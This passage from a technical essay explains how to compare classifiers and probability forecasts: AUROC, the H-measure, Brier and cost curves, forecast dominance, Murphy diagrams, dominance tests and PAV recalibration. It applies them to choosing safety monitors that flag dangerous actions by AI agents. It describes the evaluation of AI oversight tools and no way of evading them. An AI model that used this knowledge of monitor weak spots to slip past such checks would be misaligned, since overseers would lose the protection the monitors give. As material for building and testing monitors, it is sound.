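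Cost curves also make it easy to see when a classifier does worse than putting every case in the same class. In 1999 Domingos compared several methods of training classifiers for unequal costs, at cost ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 5:1 and 10:1. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of this comparison on sonar data. At 5:1 and 10:1, the decision trees did no better than a rule that put every case in the same class. Someone comparing only the trees' costs with each other could easily miss this, and the same could happen when comparing two AI monitors at a very low base rate.

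### Hand's objection to AUROC

The area under a cost curve is the expected cost when every x is equally likely. AUROC also averages over every threshold, but Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, showed that the weights in its average depend on the classifier being evaluated. His argument assumes that all deployers use the threshold that minimises their expected cost. In terms of θ, it has four steps.

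1. Let f_d(t) and f_h(t) be the densities of scores among dangerous and harmless actions. Lowering the threshold pays until the extra false alarms cost as much as the misses they prevent, which happens when θ(1 − o)f_h(t) = (1 − θ)o f_d(t). Solving for θ gives θ(t) = o f_d(t) / (o f_d(t) + (1 − o)f_h(t)). This is the share of actions with score t that are dangerous. Each threshold is therefore the best one for a particular θ. (Hand first assumes a smooth ROC curve without dents, then uses the convex hull for other curves.)

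2. An evaluator who doesn't know θ can average the lowest achievable cost over a weighting of θ. Because each θ has its own best threshold, a weighting W(t) over thresholds does the same job.

3. Let W(t) be the distribution of the monitor's own scores, o f_d(t) + (1 − o)f_h(t). Then θ(t)W(t) = o f_d(t) and (1 − θ(t))W(t) = (1 − o)f_h(t), so the average cost is

   L = o(1 − o) ∫ [f_d(t)F(t) + f_h(t)(1 − R(t))] dt.

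Each term integrates to 1 − AUROC, the chance that a random harmless action outscores a random dangerous one, so L = 2o(1 − o)(1 − AUROC).

4. Converting the weighting back to θ gives each cost parameter a weight equal to the share of actions that the monitor places at that probability of danger, once its scores are calibrated. A different monitor spreads its actions differently and so gets a different weighting.

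Hand objects that AUROC in effect weighs misses differently for each monitor. How bad a miss is depends on what the AI system can damage, and it doesn't change when the deployer switches monitors. Hand compares using AUROC to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then calling whoever has the larger number taller.

The narrow and broad monitors from the previous section show how much the weightings can differ. The narrow monitor, with an AUROC of 0.75, gives half of the dangerous actions a probability of 1, while the broad monitor, with an AUROC of 0.96, gives all of them a probability of 0.125. The next table gives the average total loss over the 10,000 actions under each monitor's implicit weighting.

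| Weighting over θ | Narrow monitor | Broad monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the narrow monitor: 99.5% at 0.005, 0.5% at 1 | 49.5 | 3.5 |
| Implied by the broad monitor: 92% at 0, 8% at 0.125 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

The broad monitor is much better under the first weighting, and the narrow monitor is much better under the second. Comparing AUROCs amounts to comparing the 49.5 in the first row with the 7.0 in the second. The 49.5 comes almost entirely from deployers who consider a miss about 200 times as bad as a false alarm, and the 7.0 almost entirely from deployers who consider it 7 times as bad.

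AUROC is also the average recall when every false positive rate is equally likely. That weighting is the same for all classifiers. But Hand shows that, except in special artificial cases, fixing the distribution of false positive rates makes the distribution of cost ratios vary between classifiers, and vice versa. He would fix the distribution of cost ratios, because they belong to the problem, while the deployer chooses the false positive rate.

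### The H-measure

Hand's alternative averages the lowest achievable cost over a weighting u(θ) that the evaluator sets in advance. He rescales the result so that a perfect classifier scores 1 and one whose scores carry no information scores 0:

H = 1 − L/L_max.

Here L_max is the average cost of flagging everything when θ is below the base rate and nothing when θ is above it. Hand wanted researchers to choose u from their own knowledge of the costs, and also to report results with a standard u so that others could compare them. He rejected a uniform distribution as the standard because it makes extreme cost ratios as likely as moderate ones. He chose the Beta(2, 2) distribution instead, u(θ) = 6θ(1 − θ), which peaks at θ = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends, though he called this choice arbitrary.

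In a small dataset of bank customers, Hand found that AUROC and H ranked two classifiers in opposite orders. A classifier based on age, dependants and phone ownership had an AUROC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038. Another, based on home value, debts and outgoings, had a higher AUROC (0.591) but a lower H (0.035). Both classifiers were close to useless and the differences were small, so the example shows only that the two measures can rank classifiers differently.

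The H measure's default weighting is a poor choice for safety monitors because it puts only about 0.03% of the weight on deployers who consider a miss at least 100 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 1% for the Brier score. The narrow monitor gets an H of 0.50 and the broad one 0.03, although the broad one is better for everyone who considers a miss more than 14 times as bad as a false alarm. AUROC ranks the broad monitor higher, as these deployers would want, despite its inconsistent weighting. A consistent measure can still rank monitors wrongly if its weighting doesn't match how deployers weigh misses against false alarms.

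Hand suggested a skewed weighting for problems in which misses are worse than false alarms, which in terms of θ is Beta(2, 4). It peaks where a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. That may suit credit scoring, but only about 4% of the weight falls where a miss is more than 14 times as bad. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) returned to the choice of default.

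### AUROC with other thresholds

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accepted Hand's algebra but rejected the assumption that deployers find the best threshold. Many users never look at a ROC curve, and the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. Drummond and Holte had been wary of relying on optimal thresholds for this reason.

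Flach and colleagues therefore separated the threshold from the cost ratio. They drew θ uniformly between 0 and 1, then independently drew a random case and used its score as the threshold. In the units of the elementary score, the expected loss is

o(1 − o)(1 − AUROC) + (o² + (1 − o)²)/4.

The second term is the same for every monitor tested on the same data, so ranking monitors by AUROC is equivalent to ranking them by this expected loss. The weighting over θ is uniform for every monitor, so Hand's inconsistency does not arise. The result holds because, at any fixed threshold, the loss averaged uniformly over θ is half the error rate. AUROC is therefore a rescaled average of accuracy over thresholds placed at randomly chosen cases.

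But this describes a deployer who sets the threshold without considering costs. If half the cases are dangerous, even a monitor with perfect ranking incurs a quarter of the maximum cost on average, because a random threshold often falls in the wrong place.

A year later, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, found a rule that does respond to costs and still leads to AUROC. The deployer ranks the cases and flags a share equal to 1 − θ. With θ spread uniformly and the two errors together costing 2, the expected loss is

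o(1 − o)(1 − 2 AUROC) + 1/3.

For a perfect ranking of balanced data, the loss is 1/12, an improvement on 1/4. It is not zero because the rule picks the best threshold only when θ is 0, 1/2 or 1, as the *Technical Note* (2011) explains.

The rule is much worse when danger is rare. It requires a deployer who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm to flag 95% of all actions, whatever the base rate. With one dangerous action in 100, the formula gives a monitor with perfect ranking an expected loss of 0.323, compared with 0.01 for flagging nothing. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also derive a version that avoids this extreme result by accounting for the base rate, but even with that version, perfect ranking leaves a loss of a twelfth of the maximum.

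Flach and colleagues also criticized the H-measure. They showed that it is the area under a cost curve, except that Hand keeps the base rate fixed instead of combining it with the cost ratio, and replaces the uniform weighting with Beta(2, 2). They thought neither change was better justified than the original. Hand thought any measure of loss must depend on the base rate. His version seems more useful for a company that knows roughly how often its agents misbehave, because it doesn't average over base rates the company will never see.

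### Brier curves and threshold-choice methods

If a monitor returns probabilities, its deployer can also trust them and set the threshold at θ. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Brier Curves*, plotted the resulting loss against the cost ratio and proved that the area under the curve is the Brier score. Their curve is the Murphy curve apart from a factor of two and a reversed horizontal axis, and they acknowledge that Murphy had found a closely related result in 1966. They added the cost curve to the same plot. The cost curve is never higher, and the gap between the two is what the deployer loses by using the stated probabilities instead of the best thresholds.

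In a small example with ten cases, classifiers A, B and C had Brier scores of 0.244, 0.240 and 0.558. When thresholds followed the stated probabilities, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues could discard C, because A and B were both better than it over the whole range of costs. With optimal thresholds, C beat A over one small range and B over another. C's ranking was therefore sometimes useful even though its probabilities were bad. The nearly equal scores of A and B also concealed differences, since each was better than the other over part of the range. Averaging the probabilities from A and B produced a classifier with a Brier score of 0.231, better than either. (This is different from tossing a coin between them, which only averages their Brier curves.)

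The 2012 paper combines these results in one framework. It defines a threshold-choice method as a rule that maps an operating condition to a threshold, and shows which familiar measure corresponds to each rule when θ is uniform.

| How the deployer sets the threshold | Corresponding measure |
|---|---|
| At a fixed value, whatever the costs | Accuracy at that threshold |
| At a random value between 0 and 1 | Mean absolute error |
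| At θ | Brier score |
| To flag a random share of cases | AUROC |
| To flag a share that depends on θ | AUROC |
| At the value with the lowest cost for each θ | Area under the cost curve |

The choice of rule can reverse a comparison. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested a naive Bayes model and a decision tree on the same data. Naive Bayes had the higher AUROC (0.791 against 0.671) but the worse Brier score (0.328 against 0.231).

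| Threshold rule | Expected loss, naive Bayes | Expected loss, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Set at the cost ratio | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Share flagged set by the cost ratio | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Naive Bayes was the worse model when the deployer took its probabilities literally, but it had the lowest loss of all six combinations when the deployer used only its ranking. A buyer of monitors would therefore need to know both the likely cost ratios and how each deployer will set the threshold.

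### When the disagreement matters

Hand's result and the replies to it are compatible. If deployers choose the optimal thresholds for their costs, AUROC weighs those costs differently for different monitors, and no later paper in this exchange overturned that. The replies showed that AUROC consistently measures expected loss under certain other rules for choosing thresholds. In 2012 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues complained that many machine-learning researchers had concluded from Hand's work that AUROC was fundamentally flawed, although Hand had objected to it only for optimal thresholds. Neither side disputed that AUROC measures ranking.

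Hand's assumption that deployers choose the optimal threshold is more realistic for a safety monitor, at least as an aim. A deployer worried about a rare but harmful action will try to set the threshold accordingly and has no reason to pick one at random. But finding the optimal threshold requires enough dangerous examples, and the published miss rates for auto mode are based on 52 such examples.

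If one monitor's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, the dispute does not affect their ranking. The first monitor has at least as high an AUROC, and with optimal thresholds its expected cost is no higher at any θ, so every H-measure also ranks it at least as high. The measures can disagree only when the curves cross. Hand expected crossings to be common, because researchers usually improve a classifier in small steps and so compare classifiers with similar curves. He cited a 1998 study by Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi that compared a variety of classifiers on ten data sets. Only one of the data sets had a classifier that dominated all the others.

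## When one forecast is better at every cost ratio, 2014–2021

Deployers who set the threshold at θ rely on a monitor's stated probabilities as well as its ranking. ROC curves depend only on the ranking, so they can't show which of two monitors would serve these deployers better at every cost ratio. Forecast dominance, which statisticians developed from 2014 onwards, makes this comparison possible. It resembles the older idea that one source of information can be better than another for every decision maker.

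### Blackwell's comparison of information

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), David Blackwell studied when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision. The condition is that anyone who has the first source can imitate the second by adding random noise. Suppose monitor A flags 80% of dangerous actions and 5% of harmless ones. Monitor B does the same, except that it decides by coin toss on a random tenth of actions, so it flags 77% and 9.5%. Anyone with A could toss the coins themselves and get verdicts just like B's, so A is at least as useful as B for every decision.

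For yes-or-no outcomes, one monitor is at least as informative as another in Blackwell's order exactly when its ROC convex hull is nowhere below the other's.

Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg applied the idea to probability forecasters in 1983. They called forecaster A sufficient for forecaster B if adding noise to A's forecasts can reproduce the relation between B's forecasts and the outcomes.

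Both ideas require a user who knows what each forecast means. A monitor that halves every calibrated probability is as informative as the original, because the deployer can double the numbers again. But a deployer with θ = 0.3 who takes the halved numbers literally will let through an action with a true probability of 0.4, because its score is 0.2. In the extreme case, a monitor gives every dangerous action a probability of 0 and every harmless one a probability of 1. Its information is perfect in Blackwell's sense, because the deployer can swap the 0s and 1s. A deployer who took it literally would get every decision wrong and would do better with a monitor that always reports the base rate.

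Forecast dominance compares monitors as the literal deployer would use them.

### Dominance and the Murphy diagram

Ehm and colleagues treat the forecasts and the outcome as random quantities with a joint distribution. Forecast A dominates forecast B if A's expected score is no higher than B's under every proper scoring rule. Nobody could check every rule separately, but the mixture theorem makes this unnecessary, because it expresses each proper score as a weighted average of elementary scores. Let s_A(θ) and s_B(θ) be the mean elementary scores of the two monitors. For a proper score S with weighting H,

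mean S of A − mean S of B = ∫₀¹ [s_A(θ) − s_B(θ)] dH(θ).

If A's curve is nowhere higher than B's, the bracketed term is never positive. The weighting is never negative, so the integral can't be positive, and A's mean score is no worse than B's. Conversely, a monitor that is no worse under every proper scoring rule is no worse at any θ, because each elementary score is itself a proper score.

The definition allows ties and leaves many pairs of monitors unranked. It depends only on how each monitor's probabilities relate to the outcome, not on how the two monitors relate to each other. So an evaluator could in principle estimate the two curves from separate samples of the same traffic, though testing both monitors on the same actions removes some of the chance variation from the comparison.

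Which monitor is better can depend on the base rate of dangerous actions. Suppose that at θ = 0.05, monitor A flags 1% of harmless actions and 70% of dangerous ones, while monitor B flags 5% and 90%. On a test set in which half the actions are dangerous, A's mean elementary score is 0.143 and B's is 0.049, so B is much better. With one dangerous action in 1,000, A scores 0.0008 and B scores 0.0026, so A is better. Dominance on a test set full of attacks may therefore not hold in ordinary use, unless the evaluator first reweights the actions to match the expected base rate.

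A Murphy diagram plots the curves s_A and s_B against θ. The values below are for the narrow and broad monitors from earlier sections and a third monitor that always reports the base rate of 1%.

| θ | A miss is this many times as bad as a false alarm | Narrow | Broad | Base rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 999 | 9.9 | 0.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.5 | 7.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.067 | 14 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 93.3 |
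| 0.125 | 7 | 43.8 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The scores are totals for 10,000 actions. The curve for the base rate rises steeply while the monitor flags everything, peaks at θ = 0.01, and then falls slowly while the monitor flags nothing. Both of the other monitors dominate it, but neither dominates the other because their curves cross at θ = 1/15, or about 0.067.

To compare two forecasts, Ehm and colleagues also plot the difference between their curves, which makes small gaps easier to see. On a linear axis from 0 to 1, however, everyone who considers a miss more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm falls in the leftmost hundredth of the plot. A safety team would probably want a logarithmic axis, although the area under the curve would then no longer equal half the Brier score.

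Weather services have started to use these diagrams as Murphy intended. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) recommends them for thunderstorm forecasts at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. In one example, a city cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. The city needs to know which forecast system is best at the 60% threshold, which may not be the one with the better Brier score.

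### Checking a test set in finitely many steps

A curve that looks lower everywhere on a plot could still be higher over a range of θ too small to see. On a test set, an evaluator can rule this out with a finite number of comparisons.

Take one action with outcome y, to which monitor A gives probability p_A and monitor B gives p_B. If both probabilities are above θ, both monitors flag the action and get the same score. If neither is above θ, both leave it alone and again get the same score. The scores differ only when θ lies between the two probabilities. If A flags the action and B does not, then:

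- for a harmless action, A pays θ and B pays nothing, so the difference is θ
- for a dangerous action, A pays nothing and B pays 1 − θ, so the difference is θ − 1.

Both cases fit the formula θ − y. If B flags and A does not, the sign reverses. So each action contributes a straight line segment between its two stated probabilities and zero elsewhere. The mean over all actions is therefore a straight line between any two neighbouring stated probabilities and can jump only at those probabilities.

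If a straight line is not above zero at either end of an interval, it is not above zero anywhere in between. The evaluator therefore needs to compare the curves only at each stated probability and just below it (the left-hand limit). With n actions and two monitors, there are at most 2n stated probabilities, so 4n comparisons are enough. If both monitors grade severity from 1 to 10 and assign one probability to each grade, at most 40 comparisons are needed, however large the test set is.

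Leaving out the left-hand limits can give the wrong answer. Suppose a test set has one harmless and one dangerous action. Monitor A gives both a probability of 0.6, and monitor B gives both 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.6, A flags both actions and B flags neither, so the total difference is θ + (θ − 1) = 2θ − 1. At θ = 0.2 this is −0.6, in A's favour. At θ = 0.6 neither monitor flags anything, so the difference is 0. Checking only these two points would suggest that A dominates B, but just below 0.6 the difference is close to +0.2, in B's favour. At θ = 0.55, for example, A's false alarm is penalised 0.55 and B's miss only 0.45.

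The left-hand limit is also the score for a deployer who flags actions exactly at the threshold. At θ = 0.6, the elementary score itself applies to a deployer who leaves an action with a probability of exactly 0.6 alone. The difference matters when many actions have the same probability, as Loveday and colleagues found with forecasts rounded to whole percentages. Their Bureau's thunderstorm outlook moves from "nil" to "possible" at 10% and to "likely" at 30%. Loveday and colleagues set θ at 9.5% and 29.5% so that the elementary scores would put forecasts of exactly 10% and 30% in the higher category, as the outlook does.

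Ehm and colleagues applied the finite check to data that Edgar Merkle and Mark Steyvers had published in 2013. The data contained probabilities from ten forecasters for each of 21 events. They were artificial but resembled forecasts of world events that members of the public had submitted to an online survey. Only three of the 45 pairs of forecasters had a dominance relation: forecaster 3 dominated forecasters 6 and 8, and forecaster 5 dominated forecaster 10. For every other pair, which forecaster scored better could depend on the choice of proper score.

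Forecaster 3 had the lowest score over a wide range of θ, but forecasters 2, 5, 7 and 9 each did best at other values of θ. Forecaster 9 was the best only between θ = 0.02 and 0.04. This narrow range covers users who consider a miss 24 to 49 times as bad as a false alarm, who might include many safety deployers. With only 21 events, a single different outcome could create or remove such an advantage.

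### Conditions that guarantee dominance

A forecast is ideal for a body of information if it equals the true probability of the event given that information. In *The role of the information set for forecasting*, Holzmann and Eulert (2014) showed that if one ideal forecast uses at least all the information that another ideal forecast uses, the first dominates the second.

Let q be the probability that an action is dangerous, given everything the better-informed monitor knows. Flagging has the lower expected loss when q is above θ, and the better-informed monitor, if ideal, always chooses the option with the lower expected loss. The other monitor's decision depends only on information that the first one also has, so it can at best make the same choice.

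This argument doesn't require the second monitor to be ideal. Ehm and colleagues report that Tsyplakov (2014), in *Theoretical guidelines for a partially informed forecast examiner*, extended the result to show that an ideal forecast dominates every other forecast based on the same information or less, whether or not that other forecast is ideal.

One forecast can be better than another at every cost ratio even if neither is ideal, as long as both are on the same side of the ideal probability and one is always closer to it. Ehm and colleagues derive this from a property called order sensitivity. If p_B < p_A ≤ q, where q is the ideal probability, the monitors make different decisions only when the threshold θ is between p_B and p_A. Every such θ is below q, so flagging is right, and only A flags. A monitor that reports three quarters of the ideal probability therefore dominates one that reports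 half.

Krüger and Ziegel (2018), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, looked for conditions that do not require one forecaster to know everything the other knows. They begin with a formula that separates two influences on the Murphy curve. For a monitor, it follows from counting what each flag saves. Start from a policy of flagging nothing, which costs (1 − θ)o per action at base rate o. Let r(p) be the share of actions with stated probability p that turn out to be dangerous. Flagging such an action changes the average cost by θ − r(p), so

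s(θ) = (1 − θ)o − E[max(p − θ, 0)] − E[(r(p) − p) · 1(p > θ)],

where E is the average over all actions and 1(p > θ) is 1 for flagged actions and 0 for others. The second term depends only on how the stated probabilities spread out. The third corrects for miscalibration. If flagged actions are less dangerous on average than the monitor states, this term raises the cost.

For a calibrated monitor the third term is zero. A calibrated monitor A therefore dominates a calibrated monitor B exactly when the average of max(p − θ, 0) is at least as large for A at every θ. Since calibrated monitors on the same traffic have the same mean probability, this is the condition that mathematicians call convex order. Informally, A's probabilities are B's with extra spread around them. (Krüger and Ziegel point out that DeGroot and Fienberg had proved this for yes-or-no events with finitely many possible forecasts.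 It is also the case in which dominance and Blackwell's order agree.)

A calibrated monitor can spread its probabilities further only by telling dangerous and harmless actions apart more often, so the extra spread is not noise. But greater variance alone does not guarantee that one monitor dominates another. The narrow monitor's probabilities have more than four times the variance of the broad monitor's, because it assigns a probability of 1 to 50 dangerous actions. At θ = 0.01, the average of max(p − θ, 0) is 0.0092 for the broad monitor and only 0.005 for the narrow one, so the narrow monitor does not dominate.

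Convex order can rank forecasters who know different things. In one of Krüger and Ziegel's examples, the outcome is the sum of four independent quantities with the same distribution and a mean of zero. Forecaster A knows the first two and forecaster B knows only the third. A dominates, despite lacking B's information, because A's information accounts for more of the variation. Similarly, a monitor that reads an agent's commands could dominate one that reads only its network traffic, even though the traffic sometimes contains information that the commands don't.

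Krüger and Ziegel found a similar case in financial data. They forecast the daily volatility of the Dow Jones index over 3,580 days, once from option prices and once from past returns. Both sets of forecasts passed a calibration test, and the option-based forecasts were more spread out. Consistent with the theorem, Krüger and Ziegel rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts from past returns dominated and found no evidence against the hypothesis that the option-based forecasts dominated.

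Another proven result covers two imperfect forecasts, A and B, that share the same information. A dominates B if each forecast equals the ideal forecast plus a random error, the errors are symmetric around zero and carry no further information about the outcome, and A's errors tend to be smaller. These conditions fit averages of noisy estimates better than they fit probabilities of rare dangers. If the ideal probability is 0.001, a symmetric error can't be larger than 0.001, because a probability can't be negative. A monitor that usually reports 0 for such actions and occasionally 0.3 does not meet the symmetry condition.

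### Why real forecasts often fail the conditions

The economist Andrew Patton had argued that forecasters seldom meet such conditions, for three reasons that Krüger and Ziegel summarise. Each forecaster knows something the other doesn't. Their models are misspecified, which means that no parameter values would give the true probabilities. Even with a correct model, they have to estimate the parameters from limited data.

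All three apply to AI monitors. A probe and a text classifier use different information, so each can detect things the other can't. Claude Code's auto mode illustrates misspecification. Reading the agent's explanations could not make an ideal classifier worse, but Anthropic withholds them because they might make a real one worse. Estimation error is likely to be large when developers have only a few dozen real examples of the danger.

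Patton used inflation forecasts to illustrate the problem, and Ehm and colleagues repeated his comparison with data for 129 quarters, from 1982 to 2014. One set of forecasts came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a panel of economists, and the other from a survey of American consumers. Here θ is an inflation rate, and the elementary score measures the regret of someone who would act if inflation were above θ. The professionals did better at low values of θ and the consumers at high ones, perhaps because the consumers' forecasts were more accurate during a run of high inflation that ended in 1992. Which survey scored better could therefore depend on the scoring rule.

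Patton concluded that anyone who commissions forecasts should announce the exact loss function in advance. Ehm and colleagues agree when forecasters are paid or compete for a prize. But a national weather service has too many users for a single loss function, and some users don't know their costs or keep them confidential.

Krüger and Ziegel are somewhat more optimistic than Patton, since one highly imperfect forecast can dominate another. At five forecast horizons, they compared the professionals' inflation forecasts with two simple rules, one that repeated the latest figure and one that averaged the last four. In six of the ten comparisons, the estimates satisfied a sufficient condition for the professionals' forecasts to dominate, even though those forecasts were not calibrated. The condition assumes that forecasts and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, so it does not apply to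 yes-or-no events.

### Testing dominance with limited data

The finite check shows whether one monitor dominates another on a particular test set. A deployer wants to know whether it would also do so on future traffic, but the result may not carry over because the test set is only a sample.

Ehm and colleagues plot a 95% confidence band around the mean score difference at each θ, based on an estimate of how much that difference would vary between samples. In the inflation example, the band included zero at every θ, so even the crossing of the two curves could have been due to chance. They also compared professional forecasters with a statistical model based on interest rates, using the probability each gave that the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter, over 186 quarters. The forecasters had lower scores at every θ, but the band excluded zero only at low θ.

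Each of these intervals is valid for one θ chosen in advance, but together they don't test dominance. If two monitors were equally good at every θ, the interval at any given θ would wrongly exclude zero about 5% of the time, and the chance of this happening at one or more thresholds is higher. It would be 64% for 20 independent comparisons, but scores at neighbouring thresholds are strongly related, so the true figure is lower and hard to calculate.

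Ehm and Krüger (2017), in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, test all values of θ together. An evaluator could use their method to test the hypothesis that monitor A dominates monitor B.

1. For each action, calculate A's elementary score minus B's at every θ.
2. Add these curves up and measure the area where the total is above zero, which is where A did worse.
3. Toss a coin for each action. On tails, reverse the sign of that action's whole curve, as if the two monitors had swapped names. Measure the area again, and repeat this 1,000 times.
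4. Reject the hypothesis if the real area is larger than, say, 95% of the random ones.

Reversing the whole curve at once preserves the relation between neighbouring thresholds, so the test needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons. For the recession forecasts, the test rejected the hypothesis that the statistical model dominated the professionals (p = 0.01), but not the hypothesis that the professionals dominated the model (p = 0.99).

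The theory has a gap because the coin tosses simulate two forecasters who are equally good on every occasion, whereas A might be better on some occasions and worse on others, with the differences cancelling out. The random curves then vary more than the real one, which should make the test less likely to reject a true hypothesis. Anderson's inequality confirms this for a two-sided test of equal performance. Testing for dominance requires a one-sided version of the inequality, which Ehm and Krüger stated as a conjecture. They found no counterexample, and in simulations with 200 observations the test wrongly rejected a true hypothesis at most about 5% of the time.

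A safety team should also be careful with the area in step 2. It weights θ uniformly, as the Brier score does, so a disadvantage confined to very low θ barely changes it. Ehm and Krüger also allow the largest single excess as the test statistic, but elementary scores at low θ can be small too, because the penalty for a false alarm is low there and misses are rare.

In *Murphy Diagrams*, Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues (2017) instead run a separate one-sided test at each of 50 thresholds. They then correct the p-values for the number of tests, using a method by Westfall and Young that also relies on randomly swapping the forecasters' names. They reject dominance if the smallest corrected p-value is below the chosen level. They designed the test for forecasts of expected shortfall, a bank's average loss on its worst days, but it works with a monitor's elementary scores too. This test also lacks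 a full proof. Swapping names assumes that the two forecasters' scores are interchangeable, which is a stronger assumption than equal averages.

In their basic form, both tests swap the names independently for each forecast. But an agent's actions within a session are not independent, since a monitor that misinterprets the task may score all of them wrongly. An evaluator should therefore swap the names for a whole session at once.

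The tests can reject dominance but can't establish it, because dominance is the null hypothesis. Ziegel and colleagues compared a model of stock returns that used prices from within each day with one that used only closing prices. For the American S&P 500 index, they rejected the hypothesis that the closing-price model dominated. For the German DAX index, they couldn't reject dominance in either direction (p-values of 0.17 and 0.92), so the results didn't show which model was better or whether the curves crossed.

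Such results are probably common for safety monitors at low θ, where the comparison depends almost entirely on the dangerous actions that one monitor catches and the other misses. Suppose two monitors disagree on only four dangerous actions, and A catches all four. If the monitors were equally good, this would happen with probability 1/16, or about 6%, so we could not reject, at the usual 5% level, the hypothesis that B is at least as good.

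## Calibration and the crossing of curves, 2014–2024

A Murphy curve can be high because the monitor is bad at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, or because it ranks them well but assigns the wrong probabilities. The second fault is often easy to fix, so someone choosing between two monitors whose Murphy curves cross should find out which fault is raising the curves. ROC curves help because they depend only on the ranking, not on calibration.

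Dimitriadis and colleagues show the difference with an idealised example in which the true probabilities of danger are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One monitor reports them exactly. Another reports 3/8 plus a quarter of the true probability, so all its reports lie between 0.375 and 0.625. Both rank every pair of actions the same way, so they have the same ROC curve. But a deployer with θ = 0.2 who takes the second monitor's reports at face value flags every action, and the mean elementary score is 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the first monitor. At θ = 0.4 the scores are 0.165 and 0.12. The two Murphy curves touch only at θ = 0.5, where both monitors flag the same half of the actions.

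### Recalibration by pooling neighbouring scores

Recalibration replaces each score with an estimate of how often actions with that score are dangerous. The obvious method is to sort the scores into bins and count the dangerous actions in each, but the result can depend heavily on the choice of bins. In 2020, Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted observed frequencies against stated probabilities for rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger. The plots of the same forecasts looked very different with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins.

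The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm, published in 1955, determines the bins from the data. It assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of danger. *PAV and the ROC convex hull* (Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil, 2007) illustrates the algorithm with 15 scores, treated here as a monitor's scores for nine dangerous and six harmless actions.

1. Sort the actions by score. Put each in its own group, with probability 1 if it is dangerous and 0 if it is harmless.
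2. Look for two neighbouring groups in which the lower-scoring one has the higher probability. Merge them, and give the merged group the share of its actions that are dangerous.
3. Repeat until no such pair remains.

Near the bottom of the list, for example, a harmless action has a score of 0.18 and a dangerous one has 0.1. This is the wrong way round, so the algorithm merges them into a group with probability 1/2. The harmless action just above them, at 0.2, has probability 0, which is now less than 1/2. It joins the group too, and the probability falls to 1/3. The order of the merges doesn't affect the final result:

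| Scores | Outcomes in the same order (1 = dangerous) | Recalibrated probability | False positive rate if this group and all above are flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0% | 22% |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.55, 0.5 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3/4 | 17% | 56% |
| 0.45, 0.4, 0.35 | 0, 1, 1 | 2/3 | 33% | 78% |
| 0.3, 0.27 | 0, 1 | 1/2 | 50% | 89% |
| 0.2, 0.18, 0.1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 | 83% | 100% |
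| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns are the corners of the original ROC curve's convex hull, which statisticians often call the concave hull because it bends downwards. Each group contributes a piece of the ROC curve whose slope is proportional to the group's ratio of dangerous to harmless actions. If a lower-scoring group has a higher share of dangerous actions than the group above it, the curve gets steeper as it moves to the right, which makes a dent. Merging the two groups replaces the dent with a straight line. Once no violations remain, the curve has no dents.

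Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil proved that this always happens, because PAV and the usual procedure for building the hull merge exactly the same groups. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2024) gives another proof. In the example, replacing the ROC curve with its hull raises AUROC from 0.72 to 0.80. AUROC depends only on the ranking, and merging changes the ranking by turning some wrongly ordered pairs into ties.

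Of all the ways to convert the scores into probabilities without reversing their order, PAV gives the lowest mean score on those data under every proper scoring rule, including the elementary score at every θ. The Murphy curve after recalibration therefore shows the mean elementary score a deployer would get by applying the best threshold for each θ to the original scores. At θ = 1/8, for example, a deployer who treated the 15 scores as probabilities would raise five false alarms and miss the dangerous action scored 0.1, for a total elementary score of 1.5. With the recalibrated probabilities, the deployer would raise the same five false alarms but miss nothing, for a total of 0.625.

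### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

Dimitriadis and colleagues use PAV to split any mean proper score into three parts. They compare the score of the original forecasts with the score of the recalibrated ones and with the score of a forecast that always states the base rate:

mean score = MCB − DSC + UNC

- MCB (miscalibration) is the original score minus the recalibrated score.
- DSC (discrimination) is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score.
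- UNC (uncertainty) is the base-rate score, which is the same for every monitor tested on the same actions.

A good monitor has a low MCB and a high DSC. Neither can be negative, because PAV never makes the mean score worse on the data it uses, and the recalibrated forecast is never worse than the base rate. Some earlier decompositions, which relied on hand-picked bins, could give components that were negative or did not add up to the score.

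For the 15 actions, the Brier score decomposes as 0.243 = 0.071 − 0.068 + 0.240. By this score, the monitor is slightly worse than one that always reports the base rate of 60%, even though its ranking is clearly informative, because the penalty for miscalibration (0.071) is larger than the gain from discrimination (0.068).

The rain forecasts from Niamey show the same thing with real data. The next table gives their Brier scores over one rainy season. A forecaster who always gave the observed frequency of rain would have scored 0.244.

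| Forecast | Mean Brier score | MCB | DSC | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's ensemble of weather-model runs | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
| Past climate records | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| Ensemble with statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
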